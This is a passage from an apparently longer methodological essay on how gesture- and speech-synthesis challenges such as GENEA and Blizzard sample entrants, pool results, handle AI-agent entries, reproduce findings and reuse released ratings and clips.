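Asking for more commitment does not solve this. On its *Blizzard Challenge 2018* page, SynSIG tells teams to register only if they plan to submit an entry. That makes planning easier and lowers the drop-out rate, but a team that already doubts its method will not register, so nobody can count it.

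Strong systems can also be missing from a challenge. Nagy and colleagues note that the GENEA Challenges have seldom included systems from the leading vision and graphics conferences. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* suggests two causes. Teams have only about six to eight weeks to develop a system, and until 2023 they had to publish at the conference hosting the challenge, which was never a leading vision or graphics conference. The organisers have moved the 2026 challenge to ECCV, a major computer-vision conference.

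Publicity can keep companies out of a challenge. King (2014), in *Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech*, writes that weak entries began to attract attention as the Blizzard Challenge became better known. Managers or lawyers at a corporate laboratory were by then likely to let it enter only "provided that you win". Such a laboratory would enter its safest system, if it entered at all, and the challenge would show little about riskier ideas.

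These absences matter most for claims about the state of the art. The best entry shows that its level of performance is possible, but a system that wasn't entered may be better. The finding that no entry came close to human motion is weaker evidence about the field when the strongest groups are missing.

The later benchmark gives only a rough check on how well the challenges represented the field, because the dataset, avatar and exact measures had all changed. Four of its first six models had appeared at CVPR or SIGGRAPH, two conferences the challenges had missed. Four of the six came close to human recordings for realism, compared with two of the twelve entries in 2023, so the challenge may have understated what the field could do. For fit to the speech, the best of the six scored about 60%, much like the best challenge entries. The challenges' poor results for fit therefore seem to have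 held for the stronger venues as well, until the seventh model came close to human motion in 2026.

### Pooling several years

Organisers can collect more entries by combining years. King reviewed more than a hundred papers describing Blizzard entries since 2005. He argues that a single year can hardly show one technique to be better than another, because the engineers' skill also affects the result. But when several teams independently build systems with the same technique and do well over several years, their success is more likely to be due to the technique.

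Two patterns were consistent enough to convince him. In every challenge, the system that listeners rated most natural joined pieces of recorded speech, an approach called unit selection. Systems that generated speech from a statistical model sounded less natural, but listeners could write down their words more accurately. Later entries combined the approaches by using a statistical model to choose the recorded pieces, and kept most of both advantages.

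If half the entries each year had worked by joining recordings and the technique made no difference, the chance of such a system coming first nine times in a row would have been 1 in 512. The real evidence is weaker because strong teams came back year after year, but it is still much stronger than a single win. It also lends some support to clip stitching for gestures, which Kucherenko and colleagues compare to unit selection.

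Even with pooling, King could not compare the parts of the systems that analyse the text, because they differed in too many ways. A good technique also did not guarantee a good result. Many unit-selection entries did no better than Festival, an existing system that the organisers ran as a benchmark.

GENEA has less to pool, since its first three challenges had 27 teams' entries in total, on two datasets and with changing tasks. Pooling can still strengthen the evidence about stochastic systems. In 2020 two of the five entries were stochastic, and one of them came first for human-likeness, which would happen by chance two times in five. The chance of both this and the one-in-six result from 2022 is 1 in 15. This is suggestive but not significant, and the organisers noticed the pattern only after seeing the results.

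Researchers can also put systems from different years into one test, which removes differences between years. *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) tested the best representative of each older technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four newer systems. Because it used the best of each kind, the comparison shows what skilled teams achieved with a technology, and a less skilled team could expect worse results.

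### Changing one thing at a time

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. If the organisers run one themselves, they don't need many entries to find out whether that part matters in that system, because raters can compare two versions that differ only in that part.

The two GENEA 2023 baselines form such a pair, since they differed only in whether they used data on the conversation partner. They looked about equally human-like. These are their scores for appropriateness, with 95% margins of error:

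| | Fit to the partner | Fit to its own speech |
|---|---|---|
| Without partner data | −0.01 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.05 |
| With partner data | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.14 ± 0.06 |

Kucherenko and colleagues found that only the second fitted the partner better than chance, but this doesn't show that the two differ significantly. The difference is 0.08, and its margin of error is √(0.06² + 0.06²), or about 0.085, so it could be due to chance. The apparent loss of fit to the system's own speech is also within the margin of error.

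More ratings would help here, unlike in the comparison of ten entries. But the answer would apply only to this system, and another architecture might make better use of the partner's behaviour. Organisers also need working code and enough time to retrain each version, so they can test only a few of the features that interest them.

### Inviting authors and keeping entry open

For the GENEA leaderboard, the organisers invited researchers who had published models to retrain them on the benchmark's data. The organisers pay for the evaluation and offer participants co-authorship of the resulting paper. Participants don't have to design a system for a deadline or publish at a particular conference. This brought in models that the challenges had missed, but six models are still a small sample, and researchers who expect a bad result can decline.

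The six were also not fully independent. RAG-Gesture builds on ConvoFusion, and the two had nearly equal results for realism and fit to the speech. Nagy and colleagues say the similar realism makes sense given this shared origin. Treating the two as separate successes for the same kind of model would partly count one model twice.

Open entry lets the sample grow over the years, but the leaderboard also has a selection problem. According to *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard*, the organisers will probably have to turn away systems that would clearly finish in the bottom half, because human evaluation is expensive. They may make exceptions for unusual systems, such as those that work in real time. Readers will then see fewer failures, and a technique that usually fails may appear only in its successful versions.

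The filter could also interfere with research on metrics. The organisers plan to screen systems first with measures such as the Fréchet distance and then by inspecting the motion. If a system with a poor distance never reaches the raters, nobody will find out whether they would have liked it. Having raters judge a small random sample of rejected systems would reveal such mistakes with little extra work.

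### AI agents as entrants

AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, have made it much easier to enter a challenge. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest in which people trained small language models to predict web text. The model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight GPUs. More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 submissions in eight weeks. OpenAI found that agents made experiments easier to run and helped more people take part, but made it harder to review and score submissions and to decide who deserved credit for an idea.

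Agents can contribute to very good entries. In *I Stopped Coding for 11 Weeks — and Still Placed 3rd on Kaggle*, the competitor darragh describes how he and a teammate came third out of 3,000 in a contest on translating Akkadian, an ancient language written in cuneiform. He wrote no code. He sent about 10,000 of the project's 277,000 messages, and the agent, Claude Code, sent the rest. *Post-Qualification Contribution* describes six weeks of part-time work on a robot that plugs in fibre-optic connectors, in which the team got real help from its agents but also ran into clear limits.

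Even when entry is easier, some people who sign up don't finish. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day data-science competition in which teams could use any AI tools. The competition drew more than 400 registrations, but only 80 people, in 29 teams, made successful submissions. The organisers afterwards ran AI systems without human help to see where they would have ranked. Keeping these runs separate from the teams' entries lets readers estimate what people added.

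Some organisers accept AI systems as entrants. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence ranks them on their own combined leaderboard and charges €25,000 for each model beyond an organisation's free allowance, according to its *AI Model Track*. Such a fee discourages organisations from entering many versions of one model, but it also favours rich organisations.

A large number of agent entries may provide much less evidence than it seems to. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared twelve autonomous teams with the ten best human teams in a hacking contest. The strongest autonomous team would have come second, after running for about four hours at a cost of $95. But the twelve teams combined just four agent frameworks, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, with three language models. The paper names long-term planning and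 flexible tools as the framework features most associated with success. With only four frameworks, a feature shared by two of them would perfectly separate the better two from the worse two a third of the time by chance alone.

Entries that share a model also tend to share its strengths and blind spots. If every pair of *n* entries has the same correlation *r* between their scores, the effective number of independent entries is:

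*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twelve entries with a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much information as four independent ones, and a thousand provide about as much as five. When entries resemble each other, adding more of the same kind gives almost no new information about how well a method works in general.

Whether such entries count as independent therefore depends on the question. A hundred gesture systems written by one coding agent would be poor evidence that a technique works for other developers, because the agent might be unusually good at implementing it. They could be excellent evidence about a single design choice if the agent built matched pairs of systems that differed only in that choice. This would be a large-scale ablation and would remove much of the difference in skill between teams.

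GENEA would struggle to judge so many entries, because people have to watch them. In its three rating studies in 2023, it paid 1,223 raters £6 each, or about £490 for each of the 15 conditions. Rating a hundred entries as thoroughly would cost roughly £49,000.

Existing rules against duplicate entries focus more on who is on a team than on which models it used. CAR-bench, a challenge for AI agents, forbids teams that share a member from submitting substantially overlapping systems. Two teams with no shared members could still submit nearly the same system if the same model wrote both. GENEA already requires every team to describe its method, so its organisers could also ask which models wrote the code and which earlier systems the entry builds on. Readers could then group related entries before counting how often a technique succeeded.

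## Whether a challenge result can be reproduced

Someone who doubts a challenge result can repeat the calculations on the original ratings, show the same videos to new raters, or rebuild an entry and test the copy. Each check needs different materials and can reveal different mistakes.

| Check | What organisers or teams must release | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the calculations | Every rating, with its rater, clip and condition; the rules for excluding raters; the analysis code | Errors in arithmetic or software |
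| Ask new raters | The videos, questions, instructions and recruitment rules | A result that came from chance or from unusual raters |
| Rebuild an entry | Training data, code, settings and any pretrained models | Steps missing from the description, or a lucky training run |

A result can pass the first two checks and still be misleading. New raters would probably give the 2020 entries similar appropriateness ratings, but those ratings would still partly measure how natural the motion looked.

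### What counts as the same result

Researchers disagree about what reproducing a result means. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) found that views on how to define and measure reproducibility were moving further apart. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses a helpful scheme from Cohen and colleagues, which distinguishes between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. In GENEA 2023, one value is entry SG's score of 0.39 for fit to the speech, one finding is that SG scored higher than the other entries, and one conclusion is that current systems fit their gestures to speech much less well than people do.

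A new set of raters would almost never produce exactly the same score. SG's score had a margin of error of 0.07, and so would a repeat with the same number of answers. The two scores could differ by about √(0.07² + 0.07²), or 0.10, through chance alone. A second score of 0.31 would be consistent with the first and still far below the human reference's 0.81.

Belz and colleagues also analysed 34 studies in which researchers had repeated published work under the same conditions, reusing the original code and data where possible. According to *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, only 14% of the values matched exactly, and more than half were worse than the originals. Chance alone should produce about as many better values as worse ones. A likely reason for the imbalance is that developers tend to publish their best runs.

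Challenge teams can't choose which of their scores to publish, because the organisers do the rating. The winner's score is still likely to fall in a repeat, since the entry that comes first is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Suppose twelve entries would all score 0.20 with unlimited raters, and each score has a standard error of 0.034, like SG's. The highest of the twelve scores would average about 0.25, but the winning entry would average 0.20 in a repeat. SG's score of 0.39 is too high for this effect to explain.

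### Repeating the calculations

GENEA's organisers have made this check fairly easy. Kucherenko and colleagues released the 2020 ratings along with the code for analysing them. The rules in GENEA (2022) stated in advance that the organisers would keep all submitted motion and publish the rated clips and their ratings under anonymous labels, so a team that did badly had no right to withdraw its clips. The organisers have since reanalysed the 2020 ratings and found the link between human-likeness and appropriateness in that year's results.

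For the 2023 challenge, Kucherenko and colleagues list public copies of the dataset, the videos, the submitted motion and the human-likeness ratings, as well as the code for the avatar, the rating interface and the automatic metrics. They do not list the individual answers from the two tests of appropriateness.

Readers can still check much of that analysis, because the challenge paper reports how many raters gave each answer. From these counts, the standard deviation is 1.43 for SG and 1.34 for the human reference. Welch's t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

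(0.81 − 0.39) / √(1.43²/1,807 + 1.34²/1,766) ≈ 9.1

A single test needs a statistic of only about 2 to be significant, so the human reference's lead is clear even after a correction for 105 comparisons. But the counts aren't broken down by rater or clip, so readers can't use them to check whether SG's score was due to a few unusual clips.

Even a simple recalculation can reveal errors that rating more clips would not. For example, Nagy and colleagues thank Tu Anh Nguyen of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, for finding a bug in an earlier version of their code for the Fréchet gesture distance.

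### Asking new raters

To repeat a rating study, researchers need the original videos. In the developers' own study of DiffuseStyleGesture, raters put it almost level with recorded motion. In the HoloGest paper, 30 raters gave it an average of 3.70 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 4.61 for recorded motion. It then came last for realism in the benchmark by Nagy and colleagues. Without a shared set of clips, nobody can tell how much of this decline came from using different raters and how much from showing them different motion.

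GENEA's published videos could be used to repeat its evaluation directly. The closest to a repeat so far is the virtual-reality experiment, in which three 2023 entries ranked in the same order as in the challenge. That result supports the order but can't confirm the original scores, because the researchers changed the avatars, the scene and the rating scale.

Repeating an evaluation with the original materials can still give different results. *Reproducing a Comparative Evaluation of German Text-to-Speech Systems* (2023) describes a repeat of a listening test that compared synthetic German voices. The researchers followed the original instructions, though they were unsure how to randomise the order of the questions, and collected 157 responses in three weeks. Their results agreed poorly with the original ones, but much better when they assumed that the system labels had been swapped between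 the two studies. They don't know whether or when this happened, but their audio and video files suggest that the labels in their own study were right.

If the original researchers made the swap, readers have been crediting the wrong system. A similar mistake could happen in GENEA because its entries are labelled with arbitrary letters. Anyone can check the 2023 labels by running a submitted motion file through the public renderer and comparing the result with the published video. The organisers also tell each team its letter, so a team can notice if the clips under that letter aren't its own.

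*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the fifth round of a shared task in which teams repeat published evaluations instead of building systems. In 2025 the organisers added evaluations by large language models for the first time, as a sanity check. These may help to show when a repeat has gone badly wrong, but a model's agreement with one group of raters is weak evidence of what another group would think.

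The BlackboxNLP 2026 Reproducibility Challenge asks teams to go beyond repeating a study and find out whether a trivial baseline would do just as well, whether a finding holds on other datasets and languages, and which parts of a method matter. Reproducing a published number would not answer these questions.

### Rebuilding an entry

GENEA has had more trouble with the third check. The baseline that the organisers dropped in 2020 was their own re-implementation of a system by Ginosar and colleagues, and they could not tell why it did badly. An outsider who fails to rebuild a system usually cannot tell why either.

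The two baselines they kept also needed substantial changes, which the original developers made themselves. The text-only system had produced two-dimensional positions for eight joints. Its developers changed it to produce three-dimensional rotations for 15 joints, replaced its word representations and adjusted several settings by hand. The developers of the audio-only system searched for new settings and added a filter to smooth the motion. Someone who had read only the original papers would have had to work out these changes alone.

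For the 2022 challenge, Kucherenko and colleagues required baselines to have open, well-documented code and developers who were available to help. None of the top systems from 2020 qualified, so the organisers reused the 2020 baselines. They therefore could not directly compare the best 2022 entries with the best 2020 ones.

The 2022 rules made entries easier to rebuild. Teams had to submit a paper and fill in a form on the technical details of their system. They could use outside data only if it was free to the public, and they had to name it in the paper. Even so, one of the ten teams published no paper.

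A paper may also leave out the details that matter most for reproducing an entry. To rebuild GestureMaster's entry, a researcher would need to know which recordings its team picked by hand. GENEA encouraged teams to share such selections with each other and the organisers but did not require them to.

The organisers also introduced a reproducibility award, open to every paper at the workshop. They judged the final version of each paper by criteria that included:

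- how easy the work is to reproduce, ideally with documented code that "just works" when the judges run it
- how many of the results others can verify, ideally all of them
- how accessible the data is, ideally all of it public

The winner was a challenge entry from Rutgers University. *The IVI Lab entry to the GENEA Challenge 2022*, by Chang, Zhang and Kapadia, describes a system that converts text, audio and the speaker's identity into motion. They built it on Tacotron 2, a neural network originally designed to synthesize speech, and added a mechanism that focuses it on nearby parts of the input.

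This entry became the basis for both baselines in 2023. Kucherenko and colleagues retired the ones from 2020 because those baselines had fallen too far behind, and chose the award winner to give the challenges some continuity. Both new baselines finished near the middle for human-likeness, as the original entry had in 2022.

This result is encouraging but not a precise reproduction, because the settings, the rival entries, the test clips and some of the training data had changed. A system could improve or get worse and still finish near the middle against different entries. For a stricter test, the organisers could retrain the system on the 2022 data with its original settings and have raters compare the new clips with those from 2022. The award winner clearly shows that documented code has practical value, since the organisers could reuse this middling system but got no help from the better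 systems of 2020.

GENEA offered the award again in 2023 with the same criteria. However, an award goes to only one paper, and teams that don't expect to win can ignore it. The Blizzard Challenge instead made some of the conditions for reproducibility compulsory. SynSIG's *Blizzard Challenge 2023 Rules* define research as fully reproducible if teams use only publicly available pretrained models, train only on public audio, and provide their source code. Entries to the main task had to meet the first two conditions, but entries to a second task, on imitating a particular speaker, did not. According to *The Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023), the organisers encouraged teams to release code for both tasks but did not require it.

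Public data and public pretrained models leave an outsider less to guess, but without the code they may still not know how the team cleaned the data, when it stopped training or which settings it tried.

### When developers retrain their own models

Nagy and colleagues had the original developers retrain the models in their benchmark because gesture models are known to be hard to reproduce. Developers are less likely than other researchers to misconfigure their own models, so this reduces the kind of doubt raised about the Ginosar baseline.

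Each developer had to submit five versions of the motion for every test clip, generated from different random starting values, so nobody could submit only the best-looking one. This guards against a lucky sample, but an unlucky training run would still affect all five versions.

The main objection is that a model may do worse after its developers adapt it to new data, even carefully, because they may have designed it for a larger dataset or a different skeleton. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that future developers will run the evaluation themselves.

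The results don't suggest that moving to new data was the main problem. ConvoFusion was originally trained on another dataset, yet it came first of the six models for motion realism. AMUSE came fifth, although its developers had used BEAT2 from the start. A different split of the recordings into training and test data could still have hurt AMUSE, and six models are too few to be sure. For DiffuseStyleGesture, which also required a conversion between body formats, the objection remains plausible.

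Organisers could test the objection by collecting motion from both the retrained model and the original model on its original data. If raters found that the original model came much closer to the realism of recordings from its own dataset than the retrained model did to that of the challenge recordings, the adaptation would be the likely cause of the poor result. This would double the amount of rating, so it makes most sense for models that do unexpectedly badly.

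Retraining by the original developers also leaves the third check undone. It gives a fairer estimate of how good a model is, but doesn't show that anyone else could build it from the paper, because the developers may know tricks they never wrote down.

### Submitting the system instead of its output

Organisers can avoid some of these problems by collecting working systems and running them themselves, as in the Kaggle code competitions that Sculley and colleagues describe.

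GENEA's 2022 rules ban teams from adjusting their motion by hand and state that "we rely on your honesty" if a team gets hold of the recorded test motion. Code submission would enforce the ban without relying on trust, because teams would never handle the output. A team that had obtained the secret recordings could still train on them before submitting.

The organisers could also run each system several times to see how much its output varies, and run it again on new speech a year later. Any of the leading 2020 entries could then have served as a baseline in 2022, as long as the old software worked. Adapting one to the 2022 skeleton and dataset would still have required training code.

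Submitted code may contain only the finished model, so other researchers can generate new motion with it but can't necessarily retrain it or find out why it works. The organisers of AlgoPerf, the contest between training algorithms, go further and train the models themselves, which takes far more computing power. This approach also suits commercial systems poorly, since a company that offers its model only online is unlikely to hand over a copy.

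### Whether a test is spent once people share it

Sculley and colleagues argue that for generative AI, reproducibility can conflict with a more important goal. They call an evaluation robust if readers can trust that leakage hasn't affected its result. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People want to know how a generative model handles tasks that are new to it, so test questions must not closely resemble anything it has seen.
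2. Developers train these models on so much text that it is very hard to establish what a model has seen. Every major language model that Kaggle's staff had tried knew the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail.
3. A test may therefore enter some model's training data as soon as anyone publishes it or sends it to a company's servers.
4. Other researchers can reproduce a result only if they have the test, so a published, unchanging test can't stay both reproducible and robust.
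5. When the two goals conflict, evaluators should choose robustness.

They compare the conflict to the uncertainty principle in physics, which limits how precisely anyone can know both a particle's position and its momentum.

Sculley and colleagues propose repeating the procedure with new tasks instead of reusing the same test. Organisers would keep writing tasks of the same kind and give each one to many teams at once, before it can leak. The AI Mathematical Olympiad on Kaggle works this way, with new problems from an international team of mathematicians. Each result would then show how the systems did at one moment. They also want researchers to combine the results of many competitions, as medical researchers combine trials, so that conclusions don't depend on any single test.

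Ten of the eleven authors worked for Kaggle, which runs competitions, and Sculley also did the work there, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The argument may still be right, but some of the evidence for competitions as a "gold standard" is Kaggle's own experience. For example, they answer the objection that deadlines shut out good ideas by reporting that combining submissions has hardly ever improved on the top solutions, but they give no figures.

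Checking an old result requires the old test, but ranking new models requires a new one. Organisers can do both by keeping a test secret until they have scored every entry, then publishing it and writing another. GENEA did this when it released its 2022 test motion and built a new test set for 2023. LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, regularly adds new questions and holds back the most recent ones. FACTS Grounding, another benchmark, publishes half its test and keeps the other half private, so a model that does much better on the public half may have trained on that half.

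Sculley and colleagues consider both benchmarks useful but imperfect. LiveBench takes its questions from recent public material, which a model may already have seen. Testing a model that a company won't release still requires sending the private questions to the company's servers. A test that keeps changing may also become easier or harder without anyone noticing. This last problem applies equally to their own proposal, since new competition tasks can vary in difficulty.

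Their own leakage cases are another reason to publish tests eventually. They write that Kaggle's large community found many of the leaks by examining the data closely. A secret test may be safe from contamination but still contain a mistake that decides the ranking. If organisers never release the test, outsiders are much less likely to find such faults and must trust that the organisers looked hard enough.

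Organisers also need evidence that a repeatable procedure gives consistent results. They can get it by entering several systems from one round in the next and checking whether the systems finish in the same order. GENEA carried over one system from 2022 to 2023, which allows a rough comparison between the two years but can't show whether a ranking would repeat. Three or four well-documented entries from different parts of the ranking would be a much better test.

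## Comparing later systems with released challenge materials

Researchers can reuse a challenge's results to see how a new system would have compared with the original entries, without bringing the old teams back together. Unlike reproduction, which checks whether the results were right, reuse accepts them.

Outside the challenges, comparing a new system with older ones usually means rebuilding the older ones. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* examined 24 gesture-generation papers published from 2022 onward. None released the videos shown to raters or specified which clips were used. Rebuilt or retrained systems often produced jerkier motion than the originals, so a new system could appear to beat the original when it had only beaten a poor copy.

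### What researchers have taken from GENEA

GENEA's organisers release enough for later researchers to avoid this. Researchers have since used most of the materials, though seldom all of them together.

| Released material | A later use |
|---|---|
| Training and test data | Researchers benchmarked newer gesture systems on it |
| Submitted motion | Werner and colleagues showed three 2023 entries in virtual reality |
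| Rendering code | The leaderboard's organisers are building their own renderer on it |
| Rating interface | The same organisers are rewriting it to make it stable and easier to use |
| Ratings | The organisers reanalysed the 2020 scores and found that human-likeness and appropriateness were linked |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | Other researchers based their own studies on them |

In their report on the 2023 challenge, Kucherenko and colleagues cite ten works that built on the first two challenges. Three of them drew on the rating methods and two on the division into training and test data. Another used challenge data to develop an automatic assessment of gesture quality.

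Most of these uses don't show how a new system compares with the original entries. A researcher who trains on the 2022 data and runs a new rating study has the same data as the 2022 teams, but different raters and a different set of competing systems. The new system's score is therefore not directly comparable with the old scores, even if a table lists them together.

### Why old scores don't belong in a new table

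Le Maguer and colleagues extended the 2013 Blizzard Challenge in speech synthesis to test whether a voice's score depends on the other systems in the test. Listeners rated the naturalness of the older voices together with four modern systems. The older voices scored a full point lower than in 2013, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, also found that the three older systems kept their order, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared. The better voices received the highest ratings, so listeners had a narrower range in which to rate the rest.

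Listeners tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale, however good or bad the examples are. This is called range-equalising bias. The same recording may be rated 4 among poor voices and 3 among excellent ones. The new listeners might also have been stricter than those of 2013.

Cooper and Yamagishi more systematically varied which sources of speech were rated together. They started from a test in which 304 listeners had rated 187 sources from more than a decade of research, including some recordings of real people. They then ran four new tests with 200 native English speakers, keeping roughly the best half of the sources each time. The new tests reused recordings from the original, and each listener could take part in only one new test.

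| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Largest fall in a system's score | Significant differences among the top 11 | Agreement with the original order of the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | 304 | | 2 | |
| 93 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.66 |
| 46 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.48 |
| 23 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.24 |

In the original test, no listener gave any of the top 11 systems the lowest mark. When listeners heard only those 11, many gave at least one of them the lowest mark. The system that fell by 1.28 points came last in that test. The biggest falls were among the lowest-ranked systems in each test, and a few of the best systems gained slightly, whereas stricter listeners would have lowered all the scores. Listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, since they still gave high marks more often than low ones.

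The last two columns show differences between systems that were missed when the test covered a wide range of quality. Eleven systems make 55 pairs, and the original test could separate only two of those pairs. The test with 93 systems separated 11 pairs, even with fewer than half as many ratings per system. Part of the later increase may come from more ratings and from a milder correction for multiple comparisons when there are fewer pairs.

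The final column gives Kendall's tau. A value of 0.24 means that about 62% of the pairs kept their original order, assuming no ties, which is not much more than the 50% expected by chance. But the two pairs that differed significantly in the original test kept their order. The pairs that swapped had shown no significant difference, so there was already little reason to rely on their original order.

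A table of scores taken from different papers could be misleading. Tacotron 2, the speech synthesiser that GENEA's current baselines build on, scored 4.53 out of 5 in its developers' 2018 evaluation, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi warn against comparing these numbers directly because the studies differed in almost every respect, but they suspect that some of the decline came from being rated alongside stronger systems.

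GENEA's slider ratings are probably affected too. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment on a similar method for comparing audio quality, in which every test included the same reference and the same low-quality examples. Scores still changed when the researchers varied how many other good and bad recordings were in the test. So even if a human reference fixes the top of the scale, scores below it can still shift.

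GENEA's text-only baseline may also have scored so much lower for human-likeness in 2022 than in 2020 because raters saw it next to much better entries. Kucherenko and colleagues caution against carrying such ratings from one study to another.

### Rating the old clips again

The remedy is to show old and new motion to the same raters. Researchers with a new system can generate motion for the published test speech, render it with the published code and show it alongside the original entries' clips. They don't have to rebuild any old systems, and all the systems appear on the same body with the same speech.

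This need not cost much. In the benchmark by Nagy and colleagues, each rater received £5.25 for about 25 comparisons. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a reanalysis of Blizzard data in which the significant differences settled down only with 30 listeners. Thirty raters would provide about 750 comparisons between a new system and one old entry, for roughly £158 before the recruitment platform's fees. If the two systems were equally good, the margin of error on the win rate would be:

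1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 750) ≈ 0.036

That is 3.6 percentage points, or a little more because each rater answers many times. This is precise enough to detect a clear improvement, but not to separate systems as close as the leading ones in the benchmark.

Reusing the clips keeps the embodiment and the evaluation the same, but such a comparison is still weaker than a challenge because nobody controls the later team's training data or effort. The challenge teams had six to eight weeks, and in 2022 they could not use outside motion data, whereas a later team may have had a year and a much larger dataset. The choice of clips is secret during a challenge, but anyone can see it once the videos are public. The recorded human motion for the test speech also becomes public eventually, and a later system may have been trained on it without its developers noticing.

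Developers of later systems also choose which old entries to compare them with. They could test a new system against five entries and publish only the three comparisons it won. Announcing the chosen entries in advance would prevent this, as would comparing the system with every old entry.

Researchers also need to recalculate automatic metrics when they compare a new system with earlier entries. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* points out that Fréchet gesture distances from two papers aren't comparable if the papers used different numbers of samples, even if the same neural network processed the motion. If the submitted motion is available, calculating the distance for the new system and all the old entries at once takes almost no effort.

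### Comparing a system with itself

Mismatching may avoid part of the problem, because raters compare each system's output only with a mismatched version of the same output. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that these scores, unlike ordinary ratings, may be comparable across studies. A system that scores 60% should stay near 60% however good the other systems are.

The results for human motion allow a rough check of this, since recorded people should score about the same in every study if the test is stable. The benchmark counts clear preferences double, so the 2023 figures need converting. With ties split equally, the raters' answers for the human reference that year give:

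(2 × 755 + 452 + 185/2) / (2 × 755 + 452 + 185 + 217 + 2 × 157) = 2,054.5 / 2,678 ≈ 76.7%

Human motion scored 73.9% in the benchmark. This is close to the challenge's result, considering that the two studies used different recordings, speakers and avatars, and that the benchmark swapped the speech while the challenge swapped the motion.

The same conversion gives SG, the 2023 entry whose motion best fit its speech, a score of 63.5%. DiffuseStyleGesture scored 60.9% in the benchmark's latest results. This 2.6-point gap is no evidence that SG fits its speech better, because the scores for human recordings differ by 2.8 points between the same two studies. It is reasonable to conclude that both systems score far below human motion. Mismatching scores can therefore support rough comparisons across studies, but systems with close scores still need to be tested together.

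The score can also change for reasons unrelated to the system. If the passages of speech resemble each other, raters will find it harder to spot the wrong one, and every system's score will move towards 50%. Anyone who reuses the method should therefore include human motion, because its score would also fall towards 50% and reveal the problem.

### When judgements attach to documents

Search researchers can reuse old judgements more directly than gesture researchers can. At TREC, assessors decide whether a document is relevant to a query, and any later search engine that returns the same document can get credit for it. The 2023 gesture ratings can't be reused this way because no later system will produce exactly the motion that raters scored.

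Assessors can't read hundreds of thousands of documents for every query, so the organisers of TREC's main search tasks pooled the top documents from the teams' entries and had assessors judge only those. They counted everything outside the pool as irrelevant. This is fair to the entries that supplied the pool, but a later search engine may find relevant documents that none of them returned, and these would be counted as irrelevant.

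In this invented example, each system returns five documents, and the pool contains only documents A to E:

| Position | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: relevant | A: relevant |
| 2 | B: relevant | F: relevant, but unjudged |
| 3 | C: relevant | G: relevant, but unjudged |
| 4 | D: irrelevant | B: relevant |
| 5 | E: irrelevant | H: irrelevant and unjudged |
| Official score | 3/5 = 60% | 2/5 = 40% |
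| Score if assessors judged everything | 3/5 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% |

The new system is better but loses by 20 points, and it loses because it found documents that the old ones had missed.

In 2022 Ellen Voorhees, Ian Soboroff and Jimmy Lin tested how serious this is for a TREC collection from 1999. They ran modern neural search models on it and had assessors judge retrieved documents that had not been in the pool. The vast majority were irrelevant. The systems ranked almost identically under the old and the extended judgements, with a Kendall's tau above 0.99. The old collection was still fair to search engines that work very differently from those that contributed to its pool. This may not hold for a collection whose pool came from a few similar systems, or from only the first few documents each one returned.

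### Ratings as training data

Researchers can also train a program on old ratings to predict how people would rate new output. If the predictions were reliable, a new team could get a score without hiring raters.

In the VoiceMOS Challenges, teams enter programs that predict listeners' ratings of synthetic speech, instead of entering voices. Huang, Tsao and colleagues (2024), who founded the challenges to encourage methods that learn from data, describe them in a review of how synthetic speech is evaluated. The organisers published the ratings from the test of 187 systems that Cooper and Yamagishi later used. The test had 38 recordings per system and eight ratings per recording, for a total of 7,106 recordings and 56,848 ratings. Most of the speech came from earlier challenges.

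Every VoiceMOS team's program predicted the scores of poor recordings well but was less accurate on middling and good ones. This limits the programs' usefulness, because a new speech system is likely to be good, and its developers want to compare it with other good systems. Cooper and Yamagishi think the training ratings are partly responsible. Listeners who heard 187 systems of every quality made few fine distinctions among the best, so the ratings contained few such distinctions for a program to learn.

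The effect of context also limits what any such program can predict. Both tests used recordings from the same collection for the voice whose score fell by 1.28 points. A program that scores each recording on its own gives it a single score, which can't be right for both tests. At best, it can predict how listeners would rate the recording in a test like the one it was trained on.

For gestures, Nagy and colleagues suggest using their benchmark's votes to train predictors and check metrics. Pairwise votes have an advantage over scores because a predictor can learn which of two clips people prefer without learning a scale that shifts with the other clips being rated. But the benchmark's first release had only about 750 clips, roughly a tenth of the number of speech recordings, and they came from six models and human speakers. A predictor could learn to recognise those models and do badly on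 a new one.

### How much researchers reuse

In their journal paper on the 2022 challenge, Kucherenko and colleagues reported more than 500 downloads of that year's data, which shows interest well beyond the ten teams that entered. The download count doesn't measure how many people trained a system on the data or published a comparison, and one person may have downloaded it several times.

Nagy and colleagues surveyed 26 papers and found little use of the challenges' evaluation method or data. None used mismatching, though most measured how well gestures fit speech or some other input. Only one used Talking With Hands, the dataset behind the 2022 and 2023 challenges, and three used the Trinity recordings from which the 2020 data came.

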